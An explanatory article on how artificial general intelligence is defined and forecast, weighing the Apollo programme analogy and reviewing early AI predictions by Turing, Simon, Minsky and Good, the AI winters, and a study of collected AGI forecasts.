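# Confident predictions of artificial general intelligence, and what the Apollo programme does and does not show about progress

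## What is being predicted, and why is the Moon landing brought into it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI could also learn bookkeeping and then whatever else an employer needed. Older authors used "thinking machines" or "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing. Researchers have been predicting dates for AGI since the 1950s, and most of the dates now in the past went by without it. Researchers call a forecast of when AGI will exist a timeline, whether it gives a single year or a set of probabilities spread over many.

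People arguing about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive often bring up the Moon landing. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and the Apollo programme did so in July 1969. Those who expect AGI soon cite Apollo as a hard goal that engineers reached on schedule, while those who doubt it list what Apollo's engineers had that AI researchers lack. The two sides often disagree about what they are predicting, and they need to settle that before either argument can get far.

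### What counts as AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that this definition does not specify which tasks count or how many make up "most".

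Other definitions start from the human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a psychological theory that divides human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scores machines on each with tests adapted from those made for people. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory.

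Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguishes three levels of AI. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have managed, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg has described a test for minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The system must first pass a suite of all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then search for weak points for months, and it qualifies only if they find none.

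A system might be able to do any desk work that an ordinary office worker can do, but control no body and never have had an original scientific idea. Under Legg's definition, it would be minimal AGI but well short of full AGI. Under OpenAI's, its status would depend on whether "economically valuable work" includes nursing, cooking and roofing. Another system might outperform people at most paid tasks but forget what it learned within days. It could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. Someone who predicted "AGI by 2028" could therefore be right or wrong about either system depending on the definition, even if everyone agreed on what the system could do. The definition can also shift the date by years within one person's forecast, as Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

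In September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration that year, on different grounds from the first, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the new model: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither man named a definition or a test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared the model's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, and found that none of those tests is generally accepted. Astra's scores were uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics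 problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3 cautions that even a perfect score there would not prove AGI.

Each side in these disputes accuses the other of changing the standard for AGI. Legg wrote that AGI meant beating typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that it was not far off. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Legg had quietly redefined AGI, making it easier to achieve than in the sense the two men had discussed in public a year before. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes the opposite complaint, that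 critics present AGI as a human-level milestone and then declare it distant because machines miss a standard that almost no human meets. Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind and now runs it, is among those who set a high standard. He wants human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*, has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could work out general relativity.

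Forecasters also differ over which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in everyday products, and when it has a measurable effect on jobs or productivity. These events can be far apart. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software spreads much faster than motors did. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

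Wording can shift answers even among people with the same expertise. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task. When the question was about the "full automation of labor", the median was 2116, 69 years later, though the two phrases would sound nearly alike to most readers. Online forecasting platforms must settle each question by an event that a referee can check, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the target narrower and the predicted dates earlier.

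### Four kinds of claim

Even with a fixed definition, "AGI is coming" can mean at least four things.

- AGI is possible: nothing in physics or in the nature of intelligence rules it out.
- AGI will come by a certain date, or with a certain probability by that date.
- AGI will come if someone spends enough on it.
- A particular method, such as training ever larger models of the present type, will reach it.

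These claims need different evidence and fail in different ways. A missed date refutes the forecast of that date but doesn't show that AGI is impossible. One method can fail while another succeeds. The claim about spending is conditional, so it could be true even if nobody ever spends the money. Anyone who predicts a date is also claiming that AGI is possible, but a person can firmly believe it is possible without predicting a date.

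People mix these claims together in conversation. Brockman did so in an interview published in Goldman (2025), *Meet the power broker of the AI age*. "The fundamental bet is that AGI is possible," he said, which is the first claim. He then offered evidence about a method, saying there was "no bend in the scaling laws", the measured regularities by which models improve as their size, data and computing power grow. He added that the hard part was execution, which comes close to the claim about spending, since OpenAI had by then committed roughly $1.4 trillion to computing capacity. He did not give a date in the interview. He had recently described AGI as a "continuous process", and if that is right, there may be no single day to forecast.

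In 1983 the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity", a leap beyond human intelligence, was inevitable, but that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and did not matter. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) contrasts this with the more guarded view of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers the outcome likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. The paper traces much of the disagreement over AI's future to three questions that knowledge of current systems cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what period a prediction should cover, and what path technology tends to follow over the long run. People answer the third question largely by pointing to past cases.

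### Learning from past cases

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one. A couple who want to know how long their new kitchen will take can ask the builder, who will describe the plan, or they can look at how long other kitchens of about the same size took in their town. Those other kitchens are the reference class. The choice of class is rarely obvious. Kitchens in old houses or kitchens by the same builder might be a better match, and each group could give a different answer.

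The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. If 30 of the last 100 morning trains on a line ran late, the base rate of lateness is 30%, and a commuter who knows nothing special about tomorrow should start from that estimate. News of a strike or snowstorm would be a reason to adjust that estimate.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain, so one dry day does not show that her forecasts are bad. The Decoder reported that Legg put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. Whether or not it arrives by then, that outcome alone cannot show that his estimate was bad. Showing that would take a long run of forecasts, which does not exist for AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that experts lack a track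 record on this question, however well they know the technology. The forecasting platform Metaculus has shown good calibration on settled questions, but a good record on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

How likely a prediction of AGI seems depends largely on the reference class. One could compare it with earlier predictions about AI, with new technologies in general, or with large engineering projects that had a named goal. Someone who brings up the Moon landing is proposing that AGI belongs in the same class as Apollo.

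### The Apollo analogy in four forms

The word "moonshot" comes from Apollo and is now common for any large effort to reach one hard, named goal, usually by a set date. An Apollo analogy is any argument that draws a conclusion about AGI from the success, cost or organisation of the Moon programme. Four versions are common, and their conclusions differ.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
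| From doubters | Serious people doubted that anyone could land on the Moon, and they were wrong. Serious people now doubt AGI. | Those who doubt AGI may be wrong too. |
| From resources | Enough money and talent will reach any goal, as Apollo showed. AGI is attracting money and talent on that scale or above it. | The effort will reach AGI. |
| From organisation | Apollo succeeded because of how its leaders organised it. AGI is a goal of comparable size and difficulty. | Those who want AGI should organise the work as Apollo's leaders did. |
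| From missing conditions | Apollo had certain things that made success likely, such as well-understood science and a clear finish line. AGI lacks them. | AGI is further off than the comparison with Apollo suggests. |

The argument from doubters is about possibility and includes no date. Michael Kratsios, science adviser to President Trump, made a loosely related argument in the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), where he listed the Moon landing among past American feats and promised more. He was writing about science as a whole, not AGI in particular.

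The argument from resources usually starts with a comparison of size, such as Brockman's remark to CNBC that building AI infrastructure makes Apollo "almost small in comparison". To complete the argument, someone must add that effort on such a scale gets results. Apollo has also become a benchmark for spending. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* defines a national AI project partly by whether investment in computing reaches the share of the American economy that Apollo, or the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, took at its peak. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put that share at about 0.4%, or some $100 billion a year today.

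Hassabis is the best-known proponent of the argument from organisation. At a Google event in 2015, IBTimes UK reported, he said that he had meant DeepMind to be "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI". He said that more than a hundred research scientists from machine learning and neuroscience were working there on "solving AI". He repeated the comparison in a lecture that the University of Oxford (2016) recorded, and he called the company a "moon-shot" in another lecture, covered in the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*

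In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret military effort that built the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell replied that Apollo was the better model because it was public and civilian and involved the whole of society, down to scholarships for mathematics students. Their version would be much larger than a laboratory, and would pay for education, energy supply and safety research as well as the technology itself. They were advising on how to run such a programme if the country starts one, and did not forecast when it would succeed.

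Sceptics favour the argument that AGI lacks the conditions that made Apollo succeed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* says that successful moonshots, including Apollo, have both "a clear what and a clear how". A sceptic would add that AGI has neither, since its supporters disagree on the definition and nobody has shown that a given method will achieve it. Fortune (2025) made a similar argument about Stargate, OpenAI's plan with partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, but used the atomic bomb as the comparison instead of Apollo. It said that the Manhattan Project had government backing and "well-understood science", while AI's developers were gambling on an outcome that no one fully understands.

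## What did the founders of AI predict, and what happened?

Doubters who judge AI forecasts by the field's own past usually start with its founders. Between 1950 and 1970, several leading researchers predicted that machines would match or surpass human intelligence within a few decades, which did not happen. But later writers have dropped the conditions from some of these forecasts, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, denied making the most notorious of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and read them in context. He found that enthusiasm about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions.

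### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game to replace it. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and has to decide which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

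Turing conceded that he had no very convincing arguments for these beliefs, but he offered a rough calculation. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that most of the storage held visual impressions, so he thought 10⁹ digits, about half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, would be enough for the game. Engineers could already build a memory of 10⁷ digits. Speed was not an obstacle, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce roughly a billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹) if they discarded none of their work. He thought a quicker method was desirable, and suggested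 building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing gave a much longer estimate for a harder version of the game. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Later writers often conflate the two forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives Turing's prediction as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". But *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI models that imitate particular people, points out that the 70% figure belongs to his forecast for the year 2000 and was never the pass mark.

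By the end of 2000, no program could do what Turing had described. In 2014 a program that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy drew a lot of press coverage, but according to IEEE Spectrum it did not pass Turing's test. Large language models did far better. In one online game cited in *Who are you?*, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and those who faced a bot recognised it only 60% of the time.

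Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used an arrangement closer to Turing's own. Each judge held two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then chose which was the person. In some rounds, but not others, the researchers told the model to play an introverted young person familiar with internet slang. They also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes a later run with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the scores for rounds without the character. Judges had to pick one of the two, so subtracting the share who picked the machine from 100% gives the share who were right.

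| Machine | Minutes | Judges who took it for the person | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 5 | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 5 | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 5 | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5, playing a character | 15 | 59% | 41% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 15 | 56% | 44% |
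| ELIZA | 15 | 17% | 83% |

Turing had predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B both met that standard, even without a character to play, so his forecast came true about 25 years late. The machines were also much bigger than he expected. The LLaMa model contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which even at one digit each would need about four hundred times his predicted storage of 10⁹ digits. He was more accurate about method, since engineers trained these models on text, which is more like teaching his child machine than having his sixty programmers write the program.

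The 1952 forecast may have been too pessimistic. Judges in the recent experiments could ask whatever they liked, and a quarter of Turing's hundred years still remained. But a longer examination by specialists would be harder to pass, and Legg's test for minimal AGI, in which teams look for weaknesses for months, is harder still. Success at the game also depended on things other than intellect. Dolan reports that judges tended to believe they were talking to a person when they saw small typing errors or gaps in knowledge. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

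### Dartmouth and the predictions for 1967

Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. McCarthy and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten people in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy's co-authors included Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They wrote that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of a list of problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Retellings sometimes exaggerate this into a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. Their boldest claim was a conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they gave no date for this.

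Even the modest version disappointed McCarthy. Muehlhauser quotes him explaining at a conference fifty years later that "AI is harder than we thought". Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth forecast "wildly inaccurate" but add that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time, because it came from the people who knew most about the subject.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a lecture that he had written with Allen Newell. Computers were already good at problems with a numerical goal and a known method of solution. Simon argued that researchers were now learning to program them to solve problems that managers settle by judgement and intuition. His evidence included a program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw that looked for proofs of mathematical theorems, another that played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the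 University of Illinois that composed music using what he believed was Palestrina's counterpoint. He warned that successful examples were "still very few".

He then made four predictions for the next ten years, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints.

- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
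- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

Simon allowed ten years for his predictions, which set the deadline at 1967. The chess prediction came true in 1997, forty years after he made it, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a six-game match. The mathematics prediction also came true decades late. By 2026, AI systems had proved results that mathematicians had sought for generations. The music prediction is hard to judge with much confidence, because Simon did not say which critics had to agree, or how many. The psychology prediction failed, because although psychologists did come to describe the mind as a processor of information, most of their theories are not computer programs.

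Simon's most sweeping claim was that, in "a visible future", machines would be able to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He did not say how many years this would take, so critics who treat it as another missed ten-year prediction are adding the deadline themselves.

Turing, McCarthy and their colleagues all thought that programming was the main difficulty and that the machines were nearly good enough. The Dartmouth proposal describes the obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". In 1961 Minsky even thought it possible, though doubtful, that the 1950s IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. By one estimate that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 Samsung phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Nobody has shown how little computing power intelligence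 requires, so we can't strictly rule out a brilliant program for the 704. But Deep Blue and the language models that eventually met the founders' predictions ran on far more powerful hardware than anyone had in 1957.

### The perceptron

Simon and Newell worked in what became known as symbolic AI, in which people write the rules and symbols that a program reasons with. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt instead developed the perceptron, a network of simple units that learned from examples. It adjusted the strength of its connections whenever it gave a wrong answer, until it could sort one kind of pattern from another.

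In 1958 the US Navy, which was funding Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, presented the machine to the press. Newspapers reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt was less optimistic. He predicted that perceptrons might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages, but he gave no date.

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of mathematical proofs about what simple networks of this kind could not do. Networks with several layers escape those limits, but nobody in the 1960s knew how to train one, and funding for the approach soon almost disappeared. The approach revived in the mid-1980s. Today's language models are enormous networks of the same general kind, and they do learn and translate. Rosenblatt's forecast, which would have looked like a failure in 1975, has turned out to be correct.

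### I. J. Good's four dates

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "explosion" and thought people could then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Muehlhauser found four separate forecasts of when something like this would happen.

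| Year | What Good was forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 |
| 1962 | Explosive progress in science, driven by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person | More probable than not before 2001 |
| 1970 | The same | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good's 1959 formula gives a range from 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central guess. He was estimating how long the work would take if anyone completed it within a hundred years, which he considered more likely than not.

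Good based his 1962 forecast on a comparison with animals. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, but making it a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He put the total at 10 to the power of 8.7, plus or minus 1, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Money stopped being the problem long ago. OpenAI alone has committed more than two hundred times the top of that range to computing capacity.

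All four predicted dates have passed, even taking the latest year of any range. Good was unusual in giving ranges and a condition, and in publishing a later date once the first looked too early. His central guess moved from 1979, made in 1959, to 1994, made in 1970, so the expected wait grew from twenty years to twenty-four.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon returned to the subject in 1960, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Critics still quote that sentence but seldom the ones around it, in which Simon explained how people and machines would divide the work. He wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

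Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all. The passage does soften the forecast, though perhaps not that much. In economics, comparative advantage determines what someone should do given what everyone else could be doing instead. A surgeon may type faster than her secretary and still do better to leave him the typing, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. By the same logic, people could keep jobs driving diggers even if machines were better at driving them. Simon used the word "technologically" for his claim about what machines could do and "economically" for his claim about jobs, and he did not withdraw the first by making the second. His prediction about what machines could do by 1980 was wrong. He was right that people would still hold the jobs he listed, although in 1980 they also held nearly all the others.

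In 1961 Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33, and he died in 2016 without seeing it, though he had said only that it "may" happen. He was more definite in 1967, when he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when the best-known achievement in AI was a machine that played chess.

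### The article in *Life*

The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a research robot in California, "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person". Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. It would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. According to Darrach, other researchers thought the timetable wishful and asked for fifteen years.

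Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in a 1997 book he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained of "direct quotes that were imaginary or completely out of context". Raphael also said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, even though the team had been changing computer systems and had never shown Darrach a demonstration.

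Muehlhauser also points out that Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Sixteen months after the first Moon landing, Darrach wrote that with the right equipment Shakey could roam the Moon for months, collecting rocks and bridging crevices without instructions from Earth. The historian Daniel Crevier judged that it could barely manage a straight corridor.

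The evidence against the quotation is therefore strong, but it doesn't show what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no evidence that Minsky endorsed that range before 1981, by which time the optimism of the 1960s had become embarrassing. His 1967 forecast is a safer example of his confidence, because he published it himself.

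### Researchers who expected a longer wait

Most early papers on AI contained no prediction of how quickly the field would reach human-level intelligence. Some researchers who did discuss the future were cautious, the most eminent being Shannon. At a panel discussion in 1961, he argued that a computer could imitate a brain in principle, but only if somebody could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job, which is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect anything spectacular from brain-like networks for a decade or two, and he was right about that too. He thought the problem of machines outsmarting people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if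 it ever arose.

In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider predicted that people and computers would work as partners. People would set the goals and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines would not be able to do much militarily useful thinking by themselves until 1980. He allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen years to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". People have now worked with computers in roughly this way for more than half a century.

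John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, was on the 1961 panel with Shannon. McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of computing was static and "almost completely false", and Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704 would one day do. "These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce ended with a joke about the head of NASA, who had announced on television a step-by-step programme in which "each step is based on the next".

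An outsider at the time could hear both optimism and scepticism from serious people. Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than fifteen hours of study, spent mostly with optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their enthusiasm. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce, particularly after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published his criticism of the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, only about a quarter expected adult human-level machines within twenty years.

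### How the funders lost patience

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer that translated Russian into English. They had chosen the 49 sentences in advance, and the machine's vocabulary was 250 words, but newspapers reported the demonstration with excitement. The American government wanted to read Soviet documents, so it paid for a decade of research. The researchers found that choosing the right English word often requires knowledge of what a sentence is about, which their programs lacked. In 1966 an official committee reported that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The committee wrote that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government stopped funding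 the research after spending about $20 million.

The committee was right that useful machine translation was not imminent. It came decades later, through statistical methods and then neural networks, after the careers of the people who started the work had ended.

In Britain, the government asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research. He reported in 1973 that it had failed to reach its "grandiose objectives". His main technical point was the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs worked by searching through possible sequences of steps. If each step offers ten choices, a three-step problem has a thousand possible sequences, which a computer can check easily, but a twenty-step problem has a hundred billion billion. A method that solves a toy version of a task may therefore be useless on the real one, however fast the computer. McCarthy answered that researchers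 had known about this from the beginning. The government nevertheless ended its support for AI at all but two universities.

American AI researchers relied on the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, which in the 1960s let the leading laboratories spend its money almost as they liked. In 1969 Congress restricted the agency to funding research with a direct military purpose. The agency cut its grants for academic AI in 1973 and 1974.

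Many histories call this the first AI winter, a period when funding and interest in AI fall after disappointed expectations, but there is dispute about how severe it was. The big laboratories lost a great deal of funding while the field kept growing. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson remembered the decade from 1975 as "boomtimes". Membership of the main professional group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, and the historian Thomas Haigh denies on this evidence that there was a winter at all.

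Researchers became more cautious in their predictions during the 1970s. Danny Hillis, who arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, recalled finding its AI laboratory in "explosive growth". A few years later the problems were "looking more difficult", and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. A search for published forecasts by individuals found three from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match their estimates of the brain's.

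### Expert systems and the 1984 warning

Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, a narrower form of symbolic AI that businesses could use. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to one kind of task. Its builders interview the specialist and write down what they learn as a long list of rules, such as "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable". Given a new case, the program finds the rules whose conditions fit, applies them, and repeats this with the results until it reaches an answer.

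The first commercial success was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which components each customer's computer needed. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to one textbook. Two years later the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan's government announced the ten-year Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and Britain's restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

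Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mostly about useful products, not human-level AI. He calls the evidence mixed, and people who list AI's false dawns usually group this boom with that of the 1960s. Crevier, who lived through it, remembered believing that broad artificial intelligence "might still be many years away" while programs with one expert's narrow skill seemed close. Muehlhauser also found a 1982 article in *Fortune* that opened with the prospect of genuine machine intelligence but was mostly about the difficulty of getting even simple programs to work. Its author concluded that machine thought would need many more years to rise "above the idiot level". In a second article two years later, the same writer expected expert systems to beat human experts only in very few, very specialised applications. The three forecasts by Moravec and Waltz came from trends in computing power and had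 little to do with the boom.

If he is right, the failure of expert systems is weak evidence about forecasts of AGI, because hardly anyone had based such forecasts on them. It is better evidence about how investors behave when an AI product starts to sell.

Several researchers saw the danger before investors did. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott opened a panel by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, which was then much in the news. The panel described a chain reaction in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, funders would then make severe cuts, and serious research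 would stop.

The slump began three years later, though cheaper hardware set it off. Many companies ran their expert systems on specialised computers, and in 1987 they discovered that ordinary workstations could do the same job for less. The specialised computer industry, worth half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year, and most of its companies were gone by the early 1990s. The programs also could not learn, they made grotesque mistakes when a case fell outside their rules, and people had to rewrite those rules by hand whenever the business changed. By the early 1990s even R1 had become too expensive to maintain.

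## What do the collected predictions show, and how far should they lower belief in a new one?

Turing, Simon and Minsky are easy to quote because they were eminent and gave dates, so their failed predictions may be a poor guide to how people in the field usually predict. A better test needs many predictions, collected regardless of how they turned out. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the best-known collection of this kind, though one of its main findings came from a misread spreadsheet.

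### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter worked for the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. Most gave no date for human-level AI. Some writers argued that it was impossible, for instance, and others described what would follow if someone built it. Ninety-five predictions did give a date, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year so that he and Kaj Sotala could compare them.

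When a predictor gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" would become 2032. When a predictor named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. Some people had predicted a date only for superintelligence, or only for a partial form of AI, and he used those dates without adjusting them. He had to judge whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

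The predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and seven dates fell after 2100. But the predicted waits were often similar. In 34 of the 95 cases, the predictor expected AGI in 16 to 25 years, which gives some support to the saying that AGI is always twenty years away.

A cynical explanation for the bunching is that twenty years is close enough to make a predictor's work seem important, and far enough away that nobody can prove her wrong before she has moved on. The data fit this explanation but cannot confirm anyone's motive. An honest person with no idea of the answer might also settle on a round number like twenty. Armstrong's coding rules may have added to the peak, since a researcher who said "ten to thirty years" counts as having said twenty.

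By 2012, fifteen of the predictions had already failed. The times they allowed for AGI to arrive looked much like those in the other predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala thought it likely that recent predictors were repeating their predecessors' errors. The similarity is weak evidence of this, because a prediction that AGI is twenty years away looks the same on a graph whether it later fails or comes true. Also, only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures could not include any that put AGI very far ahead.

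### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala claimed in the paper that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. They attributed 62 predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts, and 34% of the expert predictions put AGI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the others. If the claim were right, years of work on AI would seem to add nothing to a person's ability to forecast AGI. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014.

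Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the data had never divided people into experts and non-experts. She found that the column in question recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and that exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority". The label seemed to cover both experts who gave their intuition without further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Sotala agreed that this must be what had happened.

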